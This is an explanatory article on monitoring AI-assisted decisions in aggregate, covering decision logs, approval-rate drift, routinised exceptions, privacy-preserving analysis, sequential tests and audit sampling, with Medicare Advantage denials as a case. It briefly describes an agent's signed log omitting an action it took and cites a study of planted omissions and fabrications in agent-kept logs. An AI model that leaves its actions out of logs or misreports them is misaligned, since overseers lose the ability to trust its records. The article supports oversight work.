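# Monitoring AI-assisted decisions in the aggregate: drift, rising approval rates and exceptions that become routine

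## What aggregate monitoring watches and what it needs recorded

Aggregate monitoring means watching rates, mixes and trends over many decisions rather than judging each one alone. It applies wherever an organisation lets an AI system suggest or take actions while people, or other AI models, approve them. For example, a shop may use such a system to handle refunds, and a programmer may use one that asks before it runs a command. Each approval can look reasonable while the overall pattern of decisions changes over months.

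The arrangement has four parts. The AI system makes a *proposal*, which is an action it suggests or is about to take, not yet approved. A *reviewer*, who may be a person or another model, approves or rejects the proposal. If the reviewer approves, the *action* follows, and money leaves an account. The *outcome* is what results from the action, and it can take weeks to appear, for instance when a customer who got a refund never returns the goods.

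*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the task layer (the AI system, the people working with it and the rules they work under) from an oversight layer, whose staff watch the task and can intervene. It also distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer following a model's results over many patients and eventually retraining it. Systemic oversight often uses aggregate data from days or weeks. Aggregate monitoring is systemic oversight, and it has to cover the reviewers as well as the AI system because both can change.

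### The refund desk and three kinds of change

The example from here on is an invented refund desk. An AI system reads customers' complaints and proposes 10,000 refund decisions a week, and reviewers check all of them. The desk has a spending limit, which a reviewer may set aside in a special case. A refund approved this way is an *exception*, meaning an action allowed although a rule would normally forbid it or require more checking. The desk uses one week as its *baseline*, the past period with which it compares current figures, and checks its figures again a year later.

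| | Baseline week | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Approved | 9,300 (93%) | 9,700 (97%) |
| Rejected | 700 (7%) | 300 (3%) |
| Exceptions among the approvals | 100 | 400 |
| Approvals within the spending limit | 9,200 | 9,300 |

*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, the system's behaviour, the reviewers' behaviour or the standard applied. The table is compatible with any or all of these. Customers may be sending in different complaints, the vendor may have updated the model, reviewers may have come to trust the system, or a manager may have told everyone to be more generous.

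The *approval rate*, the share of reviewed proposals that reviewers approve, rose from 93% to 97%. This rise of four percentage points means that rejections fell by more than half, from 700 to 300. Either better proposals or weaker review would produce this result.

A *routinised exception* is one that reviewers grant so often, or so automatically, that it works as a rule although nobody adopted it as one. Exceptions at the desk quadrupled, but whether they have become routine also depends on whether the 400 were carefully argued or all cite the same reason and took three seconds each. The table shows that reviewers approved 400 more proposals than in the baseline week and that growth in exceptions accounts for 300 of them, which the approval rate alone would not reveal.

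### The decision record

The desk can calculate these figures only if it recorded the necessary data at the time of each decision. Aggregate monitoring needs roughly eight fields per decision.

| Field | Entry at the refund desk | What the desk can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Repay the full price of a coffee machine; reason: arrived broken | Follow the mix of actions, amounts and reasons |
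| Evidence shown | The complaint, photograph and order history as they stood on the reviewer's screen | Judge the case again on the same information |
| Reviewer | Staff number, or name and version of the reviewing model | See whether one reviewer changed or all of them did |
| Review time | When the reviewer opened the case and when they decided | Notice hurried review |
| Verdict | Approved, rejected or amended, with a reason | Calculate the approval rate |
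| Rule or exception invoked | Over the spending limit; long-standing customer | Count exceptions and group them by reason |
| Versions | Model, prompt and refund policy in force that day | Match a jump in the figures to a change in the system or the standard |
| Later outcome | Goods returned, payment disputed, second complaint | Estimate how many bad proposals passed |

Several recent designs for AI logs include much the same fields. For each human approval, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) records the approver's identity, the prompt the approver saw and the time. A separate field holds hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the software versions in use. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives a sample record for the diagnosis of an equipment fault, with a pointer to a saved snapshot of the evidence and a reason for each step the reviewer took. *Authorization Architectures for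 Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the rule that matched and the approval status.

The designs differ on whether to record the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log reasoning traces, including plans that the system considered and dropped. *Agent Flight Recorder* omits them on the grounds that traces differ between model versions, raise privacy concerns and may fall under a provider's contractual ban on logging. Omitting them loses little for aggregate monitoring, because rates and mixes come from structured fields and reasoning text is mainly useful for investigating a particular case.

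The verdict field needs some care. Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a logged click on "approve" shows only that the click happened under someone's account. They say an approval should be tied to the details that matter, such as the recipient of an email. At the desk, those details would be the customer and the amount. Even then, the record cannot show what the reviewer understood.

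The outcome is the hardest field to fill in, because it arrives late and has to be matched to the right record. It is also easier to observe for approvals than for rejections. The desk can see the consequences of an approved refund, but a wrongly rejected one may leave no trace except that the customer shops elsewhere.

Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, compared more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions and found none that combined the model's output, the rules applied, the links to other systems and the human override in a single record. US federal security controls, for example, list what an audit record should contain but don't give a data format for it. Solozobov proposes a format with three levels of detail: light metadata for every decision, more context for a sample, and the full record where the stakes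 are high. The paper is a single-author preprint, and he assessed the format by analysis and published benchmarks, so its performance in a working organisation is still unknown. The three levels suit the desk, which could keep a full record of every exception and a shorter one of ordinary refunds.

### Counts, denominators and actions that nobody reviewed

A manager who knows only that the desk granted 400 exceptions last week cannot tell whether the exception rate has changed. If the desk had grown to 40,000 proposals a week, 400 exceptions would be 1% of them, the same share as in the baseline week. With 10,000 proposals, the share is 4%.

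The choice of denominator also matters. Exceptions divided by all proposals give the share of the desk's work that runs outside the limit, while exceptions divided by over-limit proposals show how readily reviewers set the limit aside. Suppose reviewers granted 100 of 150 over-limit proposals in the baseline week and 400 in a week one year later. If those 400 came from 600 over-limit proposals, reviewers are still granting two in three, but the AI system is proposing over-limit refunds far more often. If they came from only 420, reviewers are now granting 95%. These situations call for quite different remedies, and the desk can tell them apart only if it also records the over-limit proposals that reviewers rejected.

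Actions that skip review also distort the figures. A *standing permission* is a saved approval that lets later actions of the same kind pass without review. Suppose the desk had let 2,000 small refunds through this way in its baseline week, all of which reviewers would have approved. Reviewers would have seen 8,000 proposals and rejected the same 700, so the approval rate would have been 91% instead of 93%, although nobody had become stricter. Worse, if the desk gave some customers a standing permission to exceed the spending limit, reviewers would grant fewer exceptions just as exceptions became automatic. The desk therefore has to log unreviewed actions too, with "not reviewed" as the verdict and the name of the permission that let them through.

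Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming assistant that can ask for permission before it runs commands, approve 97% of its permission prompts. But 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and 49.5% of active users of the command-line version have written at least one rule that lets certain commands run without asking. The 97% covers only the prompts that were shown, so it can't be used to work out what share of all commands a person looked at. The figures are Anthropic's own, and it published them to support a change in the product.

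Some actions never reach the log at all. Engineers often protect logs with signatures and hash chains, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so that anyone checking the chain can detect a later edit. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this protection from completeness. In their constructed teaching example, an AI agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows that the agent's account sent four. The checks prove only that the three logged entries are intact. They also cite a preprint by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

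The remedy is a second record that the agent does not write, and for the refund desk the obvious choice is the payments ledger. Staff should be able to match every refund in the ledger to a decision record, and every approved refund to a payment. A mismatch calls for an inquiry but does not prove misconduct. In the teaching case, for example, a person might have sent the fourth email from the same account. A legal duty to keep logs, such as the one the EU's AI Act will impose on high-risk systems from December 2027, does not by itself specify which records would settle a given claim.

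### The privacy cost

A record detailed enough for aggregate monitoring also puts the people in it at risk. Customers mention illnesses, addresses and family quarrels when they explain refund requests, and the review times together form a file on each employee. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a complete log as a high-value target for attackers, because it can hold the full task, personal data the system looked up and details of access rights.

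Much of the risk is avoidable, because most aggregate questions can be answered without reading individual cases. Weekly totals by verdict, reason and version are enough for the table above. The desk can keep those totals for years, while restricting access to the underlying records and deleting them sooner. Solozobov notes that the EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. A desk that deleted its records after six months could still compare this year's totals with last year's, but it could not recount the baseline week under a new heading.

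Free text, such as the reasons reviewers type in, is harder to turn into totals. Clio, a system Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, shows one method. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions and drops small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. A second model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining group, and a third checks the summaries for personal information. With this method, an analyst at the desk could learn that "customer threatened a bad review" had become a common reason for exceptions without opening any complaints.

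These safeguards reduce the exposure but do not remove it. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that identifying details might survive several stages, and that a summary can reveal something sensitive about a community even when it identifies no individual. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that private information can still leak through layered protections of this kind.

A stricter alternative is *differential privacy*, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect what an analyst publishes. In its basic form, it requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results, the publishing method M satisfies P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can infer about that person. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a differentially private system for summarising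 chatbot conversations. Google has since used Urania to study how people generate and edit images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which reports that study, stresses that the guarantee does not depend on a model's ability to remove private details perfectly.

Plain counts need only a little random noise added before publication. If each customer accounts for at most one exception a week, standard (Laplace) noise at ε = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 3. That is negligible for a rise from 100 to 400 but too large for the count of a single reviewer who granted three exceptions, so detailed breakdowns have to be limited to the few people who may see the real records.

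### How far the methods have come

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of this field. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The survey draws on three virtual workshops and a literature review. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for outside experts and a larger one for members of NIST's AI Consortium. The report gives a total of more than 250 participants, but its attendance figures for the three events add up to 216. For the literature review, the team started with 23 papers and followed citations and participants' suggestions until they had 87. They then sorted workshop statements and excerpts from the papers into themes.

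Six categories of monitoring came out of this:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether its infrastructure gives consistent service
- human factors: how people and the system interact, including the quality and transparency of what people get from it
- security: where it is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it keeps to laws, standards and guidelines
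- large-scale impacts: properties with wide effects on people's lives

The refund desk spans three of these categories. Drift in the AI system's proposals falls under functionality, changes in the reviewers' habits fall under human factors, and exceptions to a spending limit come closest to compliance. If an organisation gave each category to a different team, each team could easily see only part of the same development.

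Rao and colleagues' main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology for monitoring deployed AI systems are still "nascent". They base this on what practitioners told them and on literature up to June 2025. They did not test any monitoring method, so the finding doesn't show whether a particular one would work. Several of the obstacles they list affect the desk directly: logs are scattered across separate systems, monitoring can intrude on privacy, and the correct answers needed to check a system's output are often late, expensive or missing. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the publication, highlights detecting drift as one of the barriers. Workshop participants also asked for baselines and for agreed thresholds for how far a system can deviate from them before a review is triggered. The report lists both as gaps and proposes no values.

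## Why checking decisions one at a time misses patterns

An auditor who checks one decision from the refund desk's files can judge whether it was sensible, but learns almost nothing about whether the desk has changed. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is almost invisible in any single case. A short calculation shows how little evidence each decision provides and how many decisions the auditor needs to be confident of a change.

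### How much one decision reveals

Suppose an auditor doesn't know whether a decision was made when the approval rate was 93% or later, when it was 97%. The *likelihood ratio* compares how probable the result is at each rate. For an approval, it is 0.97/0.93, or about 1.04, so an auditor who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give the later rate a probability of 51%. A rejection is more informative because it is more than twice as likely at the earlier rate, but rejections are rare.

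For several independent decisions, the auditor multiplies the ratios together. Adding their logarithms gives the same answer and is easier to follow.

| Result | Probability at 93% | Probability at 97% | Likelihood ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.043 | +0.0421 |
| Rejection | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.429 | −0.8473 |

If the desk is in fact working at the later rate, 97% of decisions add 0.0421 to the total and 3% subtract 0.8473. The average contribution per decision is therefore

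0.97 × 0.0421 − 0.03 × 0.8473 = 0.0408 − 0.0254 = 0.0154.

Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to a total of ln 100 = 4.605, and dividing 4.605 by 0.0154 gives about 300 decisions. A direct calculation confirms this. At the later rate, 300 decisions should contain about 291 approvals and 9 rejections, and 1.043²⁹¹ × 0.429⁹ is roughly 100 (102 without rounding).

The 300 is an average, and the number needed varies by chance. At the later rate, about one batch of 300 in five will contain 12 or more rejections, and with exactly 12 the odds are only 7 to 1. The desk would also need more than 300 because real decisions are not fully independent. If a faulty batch of coffee machines brings in 50 nearly identical complaints, those 50 verdicts provide much less evidence than 50 separate ones. But 300 decisions are only 3% of the desk's weekly work, so anyone keeping a running count could see the change within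 a day, while someone reading scattered files might never see it.

An auditor who samples only approved refunds, as is natural when looking for money wrongly paid, can't learn the approval rate from that sample. Every file in it is an approval, whatever the rate is.

Exceptions are easier to track because they are rare. They rose from 1% of proposals to 4%, so a single exception is four times as likely at the later rate. The same calculation gives odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the later rate after about 180 decisions. The arithmetic doesn't explain the change in either exceptions or approvals, and for approvals it shows only that a rate of 97% fits the record better than 93%.

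Medical statisticians use the same kind of score to monitor surgeons, adjusted for how ill each patient was. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgical performance, gives the formula. If p is a patient's expected probability of dying and R is the factor by which poor surgical performance would multiply the odds of death, a death adds log[R/(1 − p + Rp)] to the total and a survival adds log[1/(1 − p + Rp)]. With R = 2, the death of a patient with a 2% expected risk adds 0.67, while the death of one with a 50% risk adds 0.29. The refund desk could likewise give more weight to an approval that was unlikely on the facts of the complaint. Cumulative-sum charts, a standard tool for detecting drift, are based on running totals of these scores.

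### The Shipman murders

Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered patients for more than two decades, most of them elderly women. A public inquiry concluded in 2002 that he had killed 215 people. He usually signed the death certificates himself and gave natural causes such as heart disease or old age. For a cremation, a second doctor also had to sign a form. Each certificate was plausible because elderly patients do die of these causes. The excess deaths could be seen only by comparing the number of his patients who died with the number expected among similar patients.

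Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, asked when such a comparison would have raised an alarm. The test they used adds up log-likelihood ratios as results come in and signals when the total crosses a boundary fixed beforehand. The alarm comes later if the baseline, the number of deaths expected among similar patients, is higher. The statisticians also already knew which doctor to examine. A health service that watched thousands of doctors would have to investigate false alarms too.

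*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* reports a broader trial of the same test, on 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts between 2002 and September 2007. The researchers set the test to signal when the odds of death within 30 days were at least twice the expected level, with a 5% rate of false alarms and a 10% rate of missed problems. It flagged six of 83 hospital-years, at three hospitals. The state's public reports had identified five, at two hospitals. With those error rates, the usual approximation gives an upper boundary of ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, and the refund desk would reach it after about 190 decisions on average.

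### Repeated errors, chains of steps and uneven discretion

Small probabilities are one reason why case-by-case review misses patterns. Others have to do with how organisations divide up the work.

An AI system repeats its mistakes wherever it is used. If one of fifty clerks applies a refund rule wrongly, about one-fiftieth of the cases are affected, whereas the same mistake by a single model handling all the cases affects every one. Suppose the system refunds the delivery charge twice whenever an order arrived in two parcels, which happens in 200 of the week's 10,000 proposals. If fifty reviewers share the work equally, each checks 200 proposals, of which about four contain this error. A reviewer who notices one will probably take it for a slip and correct it. Only a count of errors by type would show that all 200 have the same cause.

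Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful sequence. One reviewer approves a change to a customer's bank details, another approves a refund just below the spending limit, and a third approves a second refund on the same order. Each step is within the rules, but together the refunds exceed the limit and go to a new account. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) lists a version of this problem among the failures that checks on single components can miss. In that version, individually valid permissions combine into a chain of actions that nobody authorised. To find such chains, the desk has to group its records by customer and order as well as by week.

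Discretion is harder to check because there may be no wrong decision to find. Each reviewer at the desk can give a respectable reason for setting the spending limit aside. If they find fluent writers' reasons more persuasive than those of customers writing in a second language, the second group will get fewer exceptions even though no reviewer has broken a rule. In lending, such a pattern can matter in its own right. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues point out that under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and similar regimes, a lender's legal exposure can depend on the effects of its practices across applicants.

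The same paper, from the research laboratory of the bank Santander, simulates how this could happen with automated lenders. The simulation has 200 decision-making components, which are simple formulas and not language models, and two groups of applicants with identical true creditworthiness. Members of one group have sparse credit records, so the lenders' estimates for them are noisier, with a noise level of 0.65 against 0.30 for the other group.

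Each component calculates a cautious score, which is its estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness minus a penalty for uncertainty:

score = estimate − λ × uncertainty,

where λ measures how cautious the component is. Take two applicants whom a component rates equally at 0.60, with λ at 0.3. The one with the full record scores 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.51, and the one with the sparse record scores 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.405. With a cut-off of 0.5, say, the component lends to one and refuses the other. The local check asks only whether applicants with the same cautious score receive the same decision, and every component passes it every time.

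The components then became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses on the whole loan book. Over 400 steps, the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, averaged across 20 runs. The researchers had set 5 points as the largest acceptable gap, but the local check recorded no violations. In a second version, a monitor measured the gap directly. Whenever it exceeded 5 points, the monitor reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

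The result proves that a sound-looking procedural check can coexist with a large disparity. It says little about how often that happens in banks. The researchers built the growing caution into the model, their monitor had perfect knowledge of the gap, and they say themselves that the sizes of the effects will not carry over to real lending. There is also a simpler reading than the one in the paper's title. Since each component was making the same kind of decision about both groups, a comparison of approval rates by group within a single component should also have revealed the gap. What the local check lacked was a count by group, which an organisation can add without first building a system to govern its whole population of agents. (The paper's other simulation concerns early warning of drift.)

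### Denials of care in Medicare Advantage

The best-documented real case concerns refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers. Medicare Advantage is the privately run alternative to Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Post-acute care, which follows a hospital stay, is expensive and often needs this approval. Patients receive it in skilled nursing facilities, rehabilitation facilities with intensive therapy, or long-term acute care hospitals for the most seriously ill.

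*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined the three largest insurers in the programme. The staff obtained yearly figures for 2019 to 2022 that the companies did not have to publish, and more than 280,000 pages of documents. The table shows the share of requests that the insurers initially denied. The combined rates for Humana and CVS are calculated from the report's figures for each type of facility.

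| Initial denials | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, all post-acute care | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| – skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| – rehabilitation facilities | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| – long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, all post-acute care | 20.7% | 20.2% | 22.1% | 24.6% |
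| CVS, all post-acute care | 24.1% | 24.6% | 24.5% | 25.9% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose by about 160% between 2019 and 2022. (The report gives 172%, which does not match its own percentages.) A change in *case mix*, the proportions of different kinds of case, does not explain the rise. If the company had applied its 2022 denial rate for each kind of case to the requests it received in 2019, it would still have denied 22.6% of them.

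Someone reading individual files would have struggled to see any of this. The criteria for post-acute care include whether an illness is "complex enough" for further hospital treatment, and two honest doctors can disagree about that. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations argues that this flexibility makes a wrongful denial hard to detect without close inspection.

The published total did not show the rise in post-acute denials either. UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate went from 7.3% to 7.6% over the same period, because post-acute care makes up only a small part of all requests. The agency that runs Medicare collected only overall figures. The rise became visible when Senate staff asked for the figures by type of care.

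During these years UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of its review. In early 2021 it tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed staff review. According to the minutes of an internal committee, handling was faster and there was "an increase in adverse determination rate" because the original reviewers had missed evidence. In April 2021 the committee approved a second tool, which points clinicians to the relevant evidence and had saved six to ten minutes per review in tests. The company was also moving its post-acute reviews to naviHealth, a sister company with an algorithm that predicts how much care a patient will need. In 2022, naviHealth's first full year in charge, the denial rate for skilled nursing was nine times that of 2019.

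All three insurers told the Senate staff that their automated tools could only approve requests and that a person made every denial. UnitedHealthcare added that naviHealth's algorithm did not decide on admissions and that an internal presentation suggesting otherwise was mistaken. CVS acknowledged that its reviewers could see its tools' output but said it had not directed them to read or rely on it.

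The report does not prove that automation caused the rise. UnitedHealthcare's rate had started to climb in 2020, before the committee considered either tool. The pandemic also affected the figures, because the government relaxed some admission rules from March 2020 to May 2023. CVS was building automated tools too, and its denial rate barely changed. At Humana, the denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, but the staff found no evidence that software was responsible and pointed to training sessions that stressed the cost of these hospitals. A higher denial rate also does not show by itself that the extra denials were wrong. UnitedHealthcare's minutes contain an innocent explanation, and doctors would have to review a sample of the cases again to test it.

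The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) sampled requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019 and found that 13% of them met Medicare's coverage rules.

In June 2026 the inspector general published two further reports on the 19 largest Medicare Advantage companies. According to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026), these companies denied 65% of requests for long-term hospitals and 54% of requests for rehabilitation facilities in June 2024. For long-term hospitals, CVS denied 80%, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%. The inspectors said they could not tell from the data how many denials were improper. The second report, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers skilled nursing. According to the AHA, the trade association of American hospitals, the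 report shows that naviHealth handled half of these requests and denied 14% of them, while insurers denied 11% of the requests they handled themselves and other contractors denied 9%. Comparing these rates is more useful than tracking one company's rate over time, although the contractors may have received different kinds of cases.

Two senators then wrote to the three insurers, asking for yearly figures by type of facility and for records of their use of AI by 28 July 2026. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* reproduces their letter to Humana, in which they say that little has changed since the Senate report. The inspectors' data cannot settle that, because they date from four months before the report came out. They also cover only a single month, which is hard to compare with a full year, and the changes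 they show are mixed. Humana's denial rate for skilled nursing rose from 6.3% in 2022 to 13.5% in June 2024, while UnitedHealth's rate for long-term hospitals was lower than in 2022.

### What totals hide

A serious objection to relying on totals is that they can hide individual errors. If the desk wrongly refuses one customer in 10,000, the approval rate changes by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Errors can also cancel out. If reviewers wrongly approve 100 more refunds and wrongly reject 100 more, the approval rate doesn't change.

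Medicare Advantage shows why individual appeals remain necessary. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95 Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026), a summary by a professional society for post-acute and long-term care, reports that the insurers denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing. Patients and providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed, which can't be seen from the denial rate alone. Appeals correct individual decisions, and the reversals are evidence about the quality of the original reviews. The 95% rate can't be assumed to apply to all denials, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Checking the 82% that nobody appealed requires reading a sample of the files.

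A combined denial rate can also stay nearly flat while the rate for every group falls. In 2020 Humana's denial rate fell in every type of facility, from 7.1% to 4.5% in skilled nursing, from 55.4% to 42.3% in rehabilitation and from 57.3% to 39.9% in long-term hospitals. But its combined rate only fell from 20.7% to 20.2%. Requests for skilled nursing, which Humana seldom denied, had dropped from about 80,000 to 50,000, so the types of care with high denial rates made up more of the total.

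The remedy is to split the figures by group. Suppose 100 of the refund desk's 10,000 weekly proposals concern customers who write in a second language, and the approval rate for those proposals falls from 93% to 73%. The desk then rejects 20 more proposals, which lowers its overall approval rate by 0.2 percentage points. Nobody would notice, because chance alone typically moves a weekly rate of 93% by about 0.26 points. Within the group, however, rejections rise from 7 to 27, far more than chance would produce.

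Splitting has limits. The desk must know which group a customer belongs to, but it may not record that, or may have good reasons not to. The more groups it watches, the more of them will look unusual by chance. Small groups also give unreliable rates. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports that the insurer Highmark Health denied 73% of requests for long-term hospitals, about the same share as Humana. But Highmark had received only 63 requests, so the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

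The calculation from the start of this section gives a rough idea of how small a group can be. If a group sends five proposals a week, a fall in its approval rate from 93% to 73% takes about 25 decisions, or five weeks, to reach odds of 100 to 1. A rise from 93% to 97% would take 300 decisions, or more than a year. The desk would do better to read every case from a group that small.

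## Choosing which decisions to review

The log counts approvals and exceptions, but it doesn't show which approvals were mistakes. Someone has to judge cases again to find those. Suppose the refund desk's auditors can re-examine only 300 of the 9,300 refunds that reviewers approved in the baseline week. They are looking for *wrongly approved actions*, which are bad proposals that passed review. How the desk picks the 300 matters because the selection that finds the most mistakes usually gives a poor estimate of how common mistakes are.

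### Random and stratified samples

In a *simple random sample*, every approval has the same chance of selection, so the share of errors in the sample estimates the share in the whole week. The desk needs no prior knowledge of the cases. But the sample will contain few cases from small groups. The desk granted 100 exceptions in the baseline week, and a random 300 of its 9,300 approvals would contain about three of them.

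*Stratified sampling* divides the cases into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose the auditors read all 100 exceptions and 200 of the 9,200 routine approvals, chosen at random. They find 30 errors among the exceptions and 6 among the sampled routine approvals.

| | Approvals | Reviewed | Errors found | Approvals per reviewed case | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
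| Exceptions | 100 | 100 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Routine approvals | 9,200 | 200 | 6 | 46 | 276 |
| Total | 9,300 | 300 | 36 | | 306 |

The raw share of errors is 36 in 300, or 12%. As an estimate for the week this is far too high, because exceptions make up a third of the sample but only about 1% of approvals. The weighted estimate is 306 in 9,300, or 3.3%. In general,

estimated error rate = Σ (N_h / N) × (e_h / n_h),

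where N_h is the number of cases in stratum h, n_h the number that auditors reviewed, e_h the number of errors they found, and N the total number of cases.

The estimate is still rough. The auditors read every exception, so all the sampling uncertainty comes from the routine cases, where each error they find adds 46 to the estimated total. With six errors in 200 routine cases, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 1.1% to 6.4%, which corresponds to about 1.4% to 6.7% for all approvals together.

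Even this range relies on the 200 having been chosen at random. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the bounds that hold without any assumptions about the unread cases. At the desk, those bounds are 36 errors, if every unread refund was right, and 9,036, if every one was wrong.

### Dividing the reviews among strata

The division that gives the most precise overall estimate is called *Neyman allocation*:

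n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k.

Here n is the total number of reviews, and S_h measures how much the results vary within stratum h. For errors with rate p, S_h is √(p(1 − p)), so a stratum gets more reviews if it is large or its error rate is close to 50%. S_h is 0.458 for exceptions, which have a 30% error rate, and 0.171 for routine approvals, which have a 3% error rate. Neyman allocation would therefore give exceptions only 9 of the 300 reviews.

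The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, would then be 0.99 percentage points, compared with 1.01 for a simple random sample of 300 and 1.18 for the design in the table. Reading every exception thus makes the overall estimate slightly less precise than it would be without stratification. It is still worthwhile if the desk wants to know the error rate among exceptions, since a sample of nine would leave a margin of almost 30 points either way on that rate. A year later the desk has 400 exceptions a week, too many to read within its budget. If the error rates hadn't changed, Neyman allocation would assign them 31 reviews.

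The formula requires error rates that are unknown before the audit. Choi and colleagues describe a two-stage solution in which auditors first review a pilot of ten cases per stratum, then use the results to divide the remaining reviews among the strata. The calculation adds half an error and half a correct case to each stratum's pilot count, because a stratum with ten correct cases would otherwise appear to have no variation. For the final estimate, auditors count the errors found in the pilot and apply the second-stage error rate only to cases outside it. Pooling both stages could bias the result, because the pilot affects how many cases are reviewed in the second stage. Ten cases are also very few when errors are rare, since at an error rate of 3%, a pilot of that size contains no errors about three times in four.

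Choi and colleagues tested several allocations on answers that the language model GPT-5.5 gave to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. The model was right 80.54% of the time. The researchers grouped the answers by the confidence the model had reported, then simulated 5,000 audits for each allocation. With 200 labels per audit, the typical error (root mean square) of the accuracy estimate was:

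- 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers from each stratum
- 2.46 points with numbers proportional to the size of the stratum
- 2.41 points with Neyman allocation, using the true error rates

The standard formula gives a typical error of about 2.8 points for a simple random sample of 200. Proportional stratification was therefore modestly better than simple random sampling, and equal allocation was much worse. Most answers fell in a few confidence bands, so equal allocation used many of the labels on bands that hardly affected the total.

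The models' stated confidence was often far too high. On a second benchmark, which includes images, the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy reached 59.6 points. Stratification tolerates this because it uses confidence only to sort cases into groups and takes the error rates from the audit. The test was a simulation in which every label was correct. In a live operation, auditors' mistakes would add to the errors above.

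### Choosing risky cases

*Risk-targeted* review ranks cases by how likely they are to be wrong and reads those at the top. The ranking might come from a fixed rule, such as flagging refunds just under the spending limit, or from a model's risk score. It is the natural choice for catching and reversing mistakes. But if auditors read only the 300 highest-scoring refunds and find 60 errors, the desk still doesn't know how many of the other 9,000 were wrong.

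*Unequal-probability sampling* is a compromise. Risky cases are more likely to enter the sample, but every case has some chance of selection and the desk records what that chance was. The estimate then divides each error by the probability of selecting it:

estimated number of errors = Σ y_i / π_i.

Here y_i is 1 if reviewed case i was an error and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the probability that the case would enter the sample. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The stratified design above is a special case in which π is 1 for an exception and 1/46 for a routine approval, so the estimated number of errors is 30 × 1 + 6 × 46 = 306.

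Pinterest has used a design of this kind daily for over a year to measure what share of views go to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain how it works. Each post gets a weight

w = C × (s + ε),

where C is its number of views that day, s is a risk score from another model, and ε is a small constant that keeps even a post with a very low score selectable. The chance of picking a post on any one draw is p = w / Σw. The estimated share of views is Σ(C·y/p) / Σ(C/p), summed over the sample.

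The refund desk could use the amount of money instead of views to estimate the share of money it wrongly paid out. Ignoring ε, a $400 refund with a risk score of 0.2 would have a weight of 80, and a $20 refund with a score of 0.05 would have a weight of 1, so the first would be 80 times as likely to be picked on each draw.

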